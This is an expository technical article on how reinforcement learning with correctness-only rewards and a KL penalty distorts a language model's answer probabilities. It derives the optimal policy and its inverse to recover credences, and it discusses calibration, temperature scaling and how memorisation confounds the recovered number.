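# Recovering a language model's credences after reinforcement learning with correctness-only rewards

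## Why a trained model's answer probabilities are not its credences

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The simplest version uses a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost every successful use of reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on all-or-nothing rewards for correctness.

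A model's credence in an answer is its degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct. Training for reward makes this differ from the probability that the model gives the answer, so a model that answers "A" 95 times in 100 is usually not about 95% sure that A is correct. Theory gives some indication of how large the difference is, which raises the question of whether one can calculate the trained model's credences from its answer probabilities.

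### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The classifiers that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) analyses also use softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

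Doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and a little under 2%, but the ranking stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* points out that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, cannot change which option ranks first and so cannot change accuracy. Two models can therefore favour the same answers and be right equally often while their probabilities differ a great deal.

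The model writes a reply by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But the same answer can usually be written as several different strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the answer Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that mean it. If those three had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and no other string meant the same, the answer would have a probability of 0.8.

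In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible output a probability of being produced. A language model is a policy at every stage of its training, but the training objective that shapes its probabilities changes from stage to stage.

### Why prediction makes the probabilities informative

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as density estimation, the statistical task of fitting one probability distribution to another. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

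Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that reporting one's true probability minimises the expected loss. Someone who is 80% sure of A and reports 80% has an expected loss of 0.500. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.545, because the loss rises more in the one case in five where A is wrong than it falls in the other four combined.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Researchers measure this by sorting answers into bins by probability and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports this comparison for US medical licensing questions. Where OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

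Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes such a comparison as the average gap between probability and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Suppose one bin holds 60 out of 100 answers, with an average probability of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80%, and another holds the remaining 40, with an average probability of 0.6 and an accuracy of 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) squares the gaps, as do some other definitions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A low ECE doesn't prove that a system knows the answers. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect score.

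Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why learning to predict text would produce calibrated answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability away from its most probable answer on those questions, until the 70% became 60%, would lower its loss (by about 0.023 per question, on the formula above). Pretraining searches for such improvements, so it should find the easy ones. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They also make the fairly weak assumption that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, where "easy" means that the model can predict, before writing its first token, how its own answers will be distributed.

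Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues support this. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 responses and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, including models with under a billion parameters.

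Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and text contains mistakes. A pretrained model's probability for an answer is primarily an estimate of how likely that answer is to come next in the text, so it tracks correctness only as far as the text does. Calibration also doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

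### The GPT-4 graph

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. Its two plots use the same subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and measure the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

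Some readers were alarmed, and one guessed in an online discussion of the release that RLHF was inadvertently training the model to lie. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, offered a more mundane explanation. If a model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, a user probably wants it to say A every time (or better, "probably A"), not to say B 20% of the time. If such a model has to choose a letter, it will put all its probability on the likelier one, which looks like overconfidence on a calibration plot. For most agents, Christiano wrote, "the probability you say yes" differs from "the probability you think the answer is yes", though the two agree in the special case of pretrained models.

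Another commenter replied that a model's answer probabilities would also match its credences after RLHF, given enough varied training data, if RLHF amounted to a proper loss on factual questions. The commenter argued that only the facts should affect how good an answer to a plain yes-or-no question is, so if the two differ, the training has failed either to draw out the model's credence or to reward accuracy.

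Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the clearest case of why a trained model's answer probabilities are not its credences, because a correctness-only reward depends only on the facts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and a model has a credence of 0.8 in A. If its policy gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. This increases with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by always answering A, even though its credence in A is only 0.8.

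| Probability of answering A | Expected cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Expected correctness-only reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.740 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.794 |

The loss is lowest at 0.80, where the probability equals the credence, but the reward keeps growing as the probability rises further. The probability can therefore differ from the credence without any dishonesty, or any preference for confident prose among human raters. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, where a student who is unsure does best by guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* likewise attributes the degraded calibration that often follows RLVR to rewards that do not penalise guessing.

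Other evidence fits Christiano's distinction. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models with post-training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a third that was further trained on preferences between responses. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT to state a probability along with its answer. On a set of trivia questions, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for probabilities estimated by sampling its answers repeatedly. So the model retained some information about correctness that its answer frequencies no longer showed. Stating probabilities didn't always improve calibration. With the same prompt on science exam questions, Anthropic's Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.265 for stated probabilities, against 0.216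 for sampled ones.

In the discussion of the graph, a reader objected that Christiano's account didn't explain why the post-trained GPT-4 was much better calibrated in the bins from 10% to 40% than in those from 60% to 90%. A model that always put all its probability on its top-ranked letter would have points only at 0 and 1. GPT-4 had points in the bins between, so training had moved it only part of the way towards that behaviour.

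Under a correctness-only reward alone, the best policy is to always answer A, whether the model's credence in A is 0.8 or 0.51. Training that reached this limit would produce the same answer probabilities in both cases. Credences can therefore be recovered from the answer probabilities only if something kept the policy from reaching that limit.

### The penalty that holds the policy back

Often that something is a deliberate part of the training. Developers keep a fixed copy of a model, usually the one they had before reinforcement learning began, and penalise the trained policy for drifting away from it. The fixed model is the reference policy, written π0. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

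KL(π‖π0) = the sum, over all outputs, of π × ln(π/π0)

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.226. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

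The order of the two policies matters. KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference policy's outputs, and for the same pair it comes to about 0.311. If the trained policy gave up on B altogether, KL(π‖π0) would be 0.511, while KL(π0‖π) would be infinite. A penalty on the former is a policy-first KL penalty and a penalty on the latter a reference-first one. (Most papers call them reverse and forward KL, names that are easy to mix up.)

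With a policy-first penalty, training aims to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π0)

where β is the weight on the penalty relative to the reward. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential factor that grows with the credence in it, so it leans towards the likelier answer without going all the way.

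The earlier model has a credence of 0.8 in A. If its reference policy gives A a probability of 0.6, the best policy answers A about 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.1. The credence is the same in both cases, so nobody can work it out from the trained probability without knowing β.

The reference policy matters just as much. If it had given A 73% and the model's credence in A were 0.5, the trained probability would also be 73%, because the reward would favour neither answer and training would not move the policy. Recovering the credence therefore requires the answer probabilities of both policies. It also requires the training rule, since with β at 0.1, replacing the policy-first penalty with a reference-first one lowers the 99.8% to 94%. Finally, it requires knowing what was rewarded, because the same calculation applied to a model rewarded for pleasing a judge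 would give the chance of pleasing the judge.

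## Deriving the trained probability and inverting it

Let p(y) be the chance that an answer y is correct. A policy that gives y with probability π(y) has an expected correctness-only reward of Σ π(y)·p(y), where Σ means a sum over all the possible answers. In this notation, the objective with a policy-first penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·p(y) − β × Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π0(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can only give more to one answer by taking it from another.

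### The formula for the trained probability

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that works by rewriting J as a distance from a target. The first step is to put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y)·[ln(π(y)/π0(y)) − p(y)/β]

Since p(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(p(y)/β), the square bracket is the logarithm of a single fraction, π(y) divided by π0(y)·exp(p(y)/β). The values of that denominator don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

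π\*(y) = π0(y)·exp(p(y)/β) / Z

The denominator is then Z × π\*(y). Moving ln Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is smallest when π equals π\*, so J is highest there. Training that reaches the maximum therefore gives each answer the probability π0(y)·exp(p(y)/β)/Z.

Calculus gives the same formula and shows why it has this form. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another raises J if p(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) is higher for the answer that gains. At the maximum, no shift can raise J, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. So an answer with a higher chance of being correct must have a higher log-ratio, ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

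Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The exponential factors are exp(1.2), exp(0.6) and exp(0.2), or about 3.32, 1.82 and 1.22. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.660, 0.547 and 0.244, which add up to a Z of 2.451. Dividing by Z gives trained probabilities of 0.677, 0.223 and 0.100.

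This policy has an expected reward of 0.483 and a divergence of 0.070 from the reference, so J is 0.448. Staying at the reference policy would give a J of 0.410. Always choosing the first answer would raise the expected reward to 0.6, but the penalty would lower J to 0.253.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, through control theory (Kappen 2005; Todorov 2007), and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Dymetman credits a 2022 theorem by Korbak and colleagues. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(p/β) in place of the likelihood. By 2022 researchers were describing KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference. The analogy doesn't make the trained probabilities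 credences, because the strength of this "evidence" depends on β, which the developer chooses.

The derivation also applies to whole strings of text, because a correctness-only reward treats all strings with the same final answer alike. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the best policy preserves the starting ratio between outputs with equal rewards. If "Paris" was two and a half times as likely as "It's Paris" before training, it should still be afterwards. The probability of each phrasing is multiplied by the same factor, so the formula also holds for the sum of these probabilities, which is the probability of the answer.

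### Working backwards to the credence

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives its inverse:

p(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) popularized this rearrangement, with a general reward in place of p(y). Their method, DPO, trains a model on human comparisons of paired responses, without a separate reward model. They call β·ln(π/π0) the "implicit reward" because a policy and its reference together define a reward.

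The term β·ln Z makes the inversion difficult. Z depends on the credences we want to recover, and for free-form text it is a sum over every possible response, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation to estimate. DPO doesn't need Z, because a comparison between two responses to the same question depends only on the difference in their rewards, where the Z terms cancel.

Differences alone don't determine the credences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a question leaves the best policy unchanged. Chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would therefore have produced the same trained policy as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

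A multiple-choice question supplies the missing fact. If exactly one of K listed answers is correct, the credences must sum to 1, and only one value of Z makes them do so. Adding up the inverse over all K answers and solving for Z gives a version in which Z no longer appears:

p(y) = 1/K + β × (log-ratio of y − average log-ratio of the K answers)

In the three-answer example, the log-ratios multiplied by β sum to −0.345. The credences must sum to 1, so the three β·ln Z terms, one for each answer, must add up to 1.345, which makes β·ln Z equal to 0.448.

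| Answer | π0 | π | Log-ratio | β × log-ratio | After adding 0.448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.304 | 0.152 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.223 | −0.296 | −0.148 | 0.300 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.100 | −0.696 | −0.348 | 0.100 |

The recovered credences match the original ones. Rounding the trained probabilities to three decimal places before inverting them would have changed the recovered credences by no more than about 0.001.

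This calculation depends heavily on the condition that exactly one listed answer is correct. If the true chances were 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a 0.3 chance that all three answers were wrong, it would still return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Adding "anything else" to the list as one more answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose answer A has a 0.8 chance of being correct and 100 other answers have a 0.002 chance each. A policy that gives one of the others has only a 0.002 chance of being right, so their combined log-ratio reflects that chance, not their total of 0.2. Treating them as a single second answer would return a credence of 0.899 in A instead of 0.8. The correct calculation counts all 100 separately in the sum, which requires knowing roughly how many serious candidates there are.

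Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate Z differently. Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's outputs, so they sample eight responses to each question from that policy, grade them and average exp(reward/β) over the eight. This works for their purpose of speeding up training on questions with known answers, where each response has a fixed reward of 0 or 1.

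Averaging exp(reward/β) over individual graded responses gives the wrong Z when p(y) is a chance strictly between 0 and 1. In the three-answer example, the reference policy is right 41% of the time, so this average would be about 3.62, while the true Z is 2.45. The recovered credences would then sum to 1.58 instead of 1. Getting the right Z would require first averaging the rewards for each answer separately, but those averages are already the p(y) that the inversion is meant to recover.

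### What a weak penalty does

With β at 0.05 and everything else unchanged, the exponential factors become exp(12), exp(6) and exp(2). The first answer now has a probability of about 0.9985, the second 0.0015 and the third 0.000018. In theory, the inverse is still exact. The log-ratios are 0.692, −5.308 and −9.308, and the same steps return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Nearly all the information about the credences is now in the probabilities of answers that the model almost never gives. The third answer would turn up about once in 55,000 replies, so someone who drew 1,000 replies would probably never see it and couldn't estimate its log-ratio. But errors in the probabilities matter less. A factor-of-two error in a probability shifts β × log-ratio by 0.35 when β is 0.5, but by only 0.035 when β is 0.05. A weak penalty is therefore less of a problem if one can read very small probabilities directly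 from the model's output scores instead of counting replies.

Without a penalty, the model's credence can't be recovered from its trained probability, because the best policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, however likely that is. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that every optimum puts all its probability on a single correct output unless training also rewards the policy for spreading its probability out. This is slightly too strong. Dymetman points out that if several outputs are certain to be correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so there are infinitely many optima.

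### How trained probabilities can misrank answers

The answer with the highest trained probability need not be the one most likely to be correct, although it has been in the examples so far. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a 0.6 chance of being correct and B with 0.4, but the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time. With β at 0.5, the formula gives A a trained probability of 0.14. Training has correctly raised A's probability, but someone who took the trained probabilities as credences would conclude that B was about six times as likely to be correct as A.

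With two answers, the general inverse simplifies to

p = ½ + (β/2) × (logit π − logit π0)

where p, π and π0 all refer to the same answer, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). (For two options this equals the difference between their raw scores, which is why the two quantities share a name.) In the example, the logit of A rose from −2.197 to −1.797. Multiplying the rise of 0.4 by β/2, or 0.25, and adding ½ gives back the credence of 0.6.

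A overtakes B only if the difference in their chances of being correct, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the reference policy's odds against A. Here, β must be below about 0.091. A strong penalty preserves the reference policy's habits as well as its knowledge.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the same effect in models trained on human preferences. They show that the reference policy's bias carries over to the trained policy even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with others of the same general family doesn't remove it. They also sampled pairs of responses from a version of Llama-2-7B and found that the reference policy's preference between the two was usually close to 0% or 100%. This may be partly due to differences in length, since a response's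 probability tends to shrink exponentially as it gets longer. Preferences between short answers to the same question should be less lopsided, but odds of nine to one are not extreme.

The two-answer inverse also provides a simple check. Because a credence lies between 0 and 1, training can shift an answer's logit by at most 1/β. With β at 0.5, an answer that starts at 50% can reach at most 88%. If its measured probability after training were 95%, the inverse would return a credence of 1.24, so at least one input or assumption would have to be wrong. But most errors are too small to produce an impossible credence, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the method worked.

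### When the reference policy is already calibrated

Suppose the reference policy's probability for each answer equals the model's credence in it, so that π0(y) = p(y). The trained probability is then p·exp(p/β)/Z. Both factors in the numerator increase with p, so the trained probabilities rank the answers in the same order as the credences, but they are too extreme. When β is 0.5, for example, credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become trained probabilities of 0.749, 0.205 and 0.046.

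Recovering p from π alone takes a special function, because p appears both inside and outside the exponential. The Lambert W function is defined so that W(x) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = x. Multiplying the trained probability by Z/β puts the equation into this form, and the solution is

p(y) = β·W(π(y)·Z/β)

We again choose Z so that the credences sum to 1, but now by trial and error. In this example, Z = 2 gives a sum of 0.85, and raising Z to 2.66 brings the sum to 1. The sum always rises with Z, so there is only one solution.

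If the reference policy contains the credences, anyone with access to it can read them directly and doesn't need to invert the trained policy. The Lambert formula is useful mainly when a developer has released the trained model but not the reference, because it requires only the trained probabilities and β. If both policies are available, the general inverse can serve as a test, since it should return the reference probabilities.

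Calibration is also a weaker condition than π0(y) = p(y), because it concerns only averages over many answers. A model could be calibrated and still have information that separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

The evidence for calibrated reference policies comes mostly from models that answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. The researchers had predicted that reasoning could break calibration, because a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach before it works through the problem.

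This matters because RLVR often trains models to reason before they answer. Suppose a reference policy chooses between two answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, and that answer has a 0.98 chance of being correct. With β at 0.5, its trained probability is 0.911. The general inverse recovers the 0.98, but the Lambert formula returns 0.77 because it wrongly assumes that the reference policy was calibrated. For models that reason first, the inversion could in principle recover a credence that the reference policy's answer probabilities don't show.

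### Why temperature scaling is not the inverse

Correctness-only training usually makes a model's probabilities more extreme. A temperature above 1 makes them less extreme, but in general no temperature exactly undoes the training. This is because training adds p(y)/β to the logarithm of each answer's probability, while a temperature T divides every logarithm by T (in both cases before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1).

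In the three-answer example, no single temperature recovers the credences. Turning the trained odds between the first and second answers into the odds between their credences takes a temperature of 1.60. For the second and third answers it takes 0.73, which makes the probabilities more extreme rather than less. In the misranking example, B stays more probable than A at every temperature, so no temperature recovers the credences.

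Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, identify the kind of training that a temperature can undo. If the reward is the logarithm of the reference policy's own probability for an output, the best policy is π0·exp(ln π0/β)/Z, which is π0 raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. Dividing the log probabilities by T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T. With β at 0.5, training cubes the reference probabilities before rescaling, and a temperature of 3 reverses this exactly. The result is the reference policy, which may or may not reflect the chance of being correct.

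Temperature scaling comes closest to the true inverse when there are two answers and the reference model is calibrated. With β at 0.5, the temperature that exactly recovers a credence of 0.6 is 1.99, compared with 1.87 for 0.8 and 1.43 for 0.99. Using 1.87 throughout would give an estimate of 0.971 where the credence is 0.99. That may be good enough for many uses, but it nearly triples the apparent chance of error.

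Another difficulty is that models usually apply temperature to one token at a time. Tomihari and Sato prove that this differs from applying it to whole responses, by an amount that depends on how spread out the possible continuations are. Suppose a model gives A and B 50% each, always writes A the same way, and writes B in two equally likely ways that share a first token. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, raises A to 67%. Squaring them token by token leaves A at 50%, because the first tokens of A and B are equally likely and squaring keeps them equal.

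### What the inverse takes for granted

The algebra is exact, so any error in a recovered credence must come from the measurements or from an assumption that doesn't hold. The main assumptions are these:

- **The chance p(y) is the model's credence.** On a single question with a fixed answer, each answer is either right or wrong and earns 1 or 0, so p(y) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if the policy has to treat many questions alike.
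- **Training used a policy-first KL penalty with a known reference policy and a known β.** Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always include an explicit penalty. They consider the formula a reasonable model anyway, because training starts from the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence. That may explain why a policy stays close to its reference, but it doesn't supply a value for β.
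- **The answer probabilities of both policies are accurate.** They must also be above zero. An answer that the reference policy never gives has no log-ratio, and in the formula its trained probability stays at zero however likely it is to be correct.
- **Exactly one of the listed answers is correct.** Otherwise the log-ratios reveal only the differences between credences.
- **The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.** Paying 2 for a correct answer has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a wrong reward scale distorts every recovered difference.
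- **Training reached the best policy, and the model was able to represent it.**

Dymetman gives a small example in which a model cannot represent the best policy. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot directly copy the first. With β at 0.1, training gave one correct sequence a probability of 97% and another only 0.5%. If the two were about equally likely before training, the inverse would put their chances of being correct 0.53 apart, although both are always correct.

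## Deciding what the recovered number is a probability of

A mathematics question has one fixed answer. For "What is 17 × 24?", the chance of being correct is 1 for 408 and 0 for every other answer, and an exact inverse would return those values. It seems that chances such as the 0.6 and 0.3 in the examples so far could not appear in the formula.

Probability theory has the same trouble with mathematical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two ways of being unsure what a known computer program will output. We may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss, or we may not have had time to work out what the program does. Thinking alone can settle the second kind, but the standard rules of probability don't allow that uncertainty. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and in formal logic a mathematical truth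 follows from any other. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

One remedy, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace at least to Savage in 1967, is to set a claim's probability to the rate at which similar claims are true. Someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π should assign about a 10% probability to its being 7. Correctness-only training produces intermediate values in much the same way, except that the policy's limitations determine which questions count as similar.

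### Questions that the policy cannot tell apart

Suppose training includes 100 questions, each asking whether the result of a long calculation is even (answer A) or odd (answer B). A is correct for 60 of them and B for 40. The model answers immediately and can't do the calculations, and the wording doesn't hint at the answer. The 100 questions form a question class, a set of questions that the model can't tell apart and so must answer with the same probabilities.

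The expected number of rewards over the whole class is 60 × π(A) + 40 × π(B). Dividing by 100 gives 0.6 × π(A) + 0.4 × π(B), which is the expected reward on a single question where A has a 0.6 chance of being correct. If the reference policy also assigns the same probabilities to the answers on every question in the class, the penalty is the same for each question and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the best policy answers A 59.9% of the time, and the inverse returns 0.6.

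So p(y) is the share of the question class, in training, for which the check rewarded y. The 0.6 describes the class as a whole, not the chance that any single question has the answer A. The class depends on the model as much as on the questions. A model that could do the shorter calculations would split the 100 questions into several classes with different shares. A model that writes out its reasoning may distinguish, partway through a reply, questions that looked alike at the start.

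In a real neural network, the boundaries between classes of questions are blurred, because an update that changes the model's answer to one question also changes its answers to others, especially those it processes similarly. The recovered number is therefore better thought of as a weighted average over questions that the model treats more or less alike.

### What memorisation does to the number

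Now suppose training repeats the same 100 questions until the model has memorised which answer to each one earned the reward. Each question becomes its own class, and each chance goes to 0 or 1.

| Situation | Trained probability of A | Recovered chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions look alike | 0.599 | 0.6 |
| Memorised, A is correct | 0.881 | 1 |
| Memorised, B is correct | 0.119 | 0 |

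The model has learned nothing about long calculations, but the inverse now returns certainty on every question. Averaging over the questions before inverting doesn't quite recover 0.6, because the average probability of A is now 0.576, from which the inverse returns 0.577.

The training objective favours memorisation, because the expected reward minus the penalty is 0.717 per question when the policy has memorised the questions and 0.510 when it can't tell them apart. Partial memorisation can be even more misleading, because it changes the mix of answers among the remaining questions. If the model has memorised 30 of the questions with answer A and none of the others, only 30 of the remaining 70 have answer A. The recovered probability of A for those 70 falls to 0.43, so B looks more likely.

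In the most extreme real case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single question about wind pressure on a sail, sampling 1,024 responses to it at every step (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). The answer is the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key listed 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. In fewer than 100 steps, nearly all of its answers earned the reward, which required answering 12.8.

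Training accuracy also converged when Wang and colleagues changed the key to 12.7, or even to 4. It did not converge when the key was 929725, which the model never guessed and so was never rewarded for. With one question in the class, the ideal recovered chance is 1 for whichever answer the key contains. Because the check can be wrong, the definition of p(y) has to refer to what the check rewarded.

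In ordinary training, which uses thousands of questions, memorisation is a matter of degree. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested for it by training six open models for a single pass through 3,609 questions. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RLVR algorithm that scores each response against others to the same question. They then collected false statements from the reasoning in rewarded responses and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. After training on a response, the models chose its false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

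These were intermediate statements, not final answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about answer probabilities. But it means that one pass can leave traces of particular questions. In the models that Atmakuru and Goyal trained on reading-comprehension questions, a KL penalty with β at 0.001 reduced the effect by only 0.52 points. This is unsurprising, because a β that small lets an answer's logit shift by as much as 1,000 when there are two possible answers.

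More passes over the training data should increase memorisation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of about 13 passes with rewards from a program verifier, in which the average reward on held-out problems fell below the reward on training problems, a sign of overfitting. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained by supervised fine-tuning memorised their training examples almost perfectly after 16 passes, with either 200 or 3,200 examples. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the full text it is supposed to reproduce. Correctness-only rewards provide much less information per response, so memorisation is probably slower, but the number of passes may still matter more than the size of the training set.

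Anyone attempting the inversion should therefore find out how many times each question appeared in training. The safest measurement on a training question comes from a checkpoint saved before that question first appeared, when rewards on other questions had shaped the policy but rewards on this one had not.

### New questions and a different mix

The check never rewarded the policy's answers to held-out questions, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them. If the policy still can't distinguish a new question from the others in its class, it will answer that question as it answers the rest. The recovered 0.6 is then a reasonable estimate for the new question, as long as new questions have the same mix of answers as the training questions.

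After memorisation there may be no such class left. Suppose the model gives each new parity question the answer to a memorised question that resembles it, and the resemblance is unrelated to the correct answer. The inverse would always return a credence of 1 in one of the two answers, but that answer would be right only 52% of the time.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains how this kind of overconfidence arises, using the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which always shows the right place. It can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the best policy there is to rely on the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been better.

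The map contains all the information the robot needs, just as the text of a mathematics question determines its answer. The uncertainty comes from the robot's limited experience of maps, and Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy optimised only on the training zoos doesn't account for this uncertainty. Similarly, a recovered value of 1 on a training question isn't evidence that the model would be certain, or right, about a similar new question.

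A model can also change differently on its training questions than on other questions. In the one-question experiment, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540, although accuracy on the training question had almost no room left to improve. By step 1,860 the model's reasoning on that question was mostly gibberish in several languages, but its reasoning on test questions still read normally.

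A changed mix of questions causes a simpler error. If only 30% of the parity questions that users ask have the answer A, the policy will still answer A 59.9% of the time and the inverse will still return 0.6, which is correct for the training set but twice the true rate for the users' questions. The mix also depends on how often training drew each question. Drawing the 40 questions with answer B twice as often as the others would have lowered the recovered chance of A to 60/140, or 0.43. Developers who drop easy questions or repeat hard ones change the mix in this way, perhaps without recording it. Tests on held-out data can detect these errors, but only for the mix of questions in the test.

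### Whether a model has credences at all

So far, the recovered number is a rate of past reward. Calling it the model's credence is a further claim, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have credences and how to measure them.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims. The first is that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for a next-token probability. Keeling and Street point out that researchers want models to be honest about their confidence and worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that could differ from the one it imitates.

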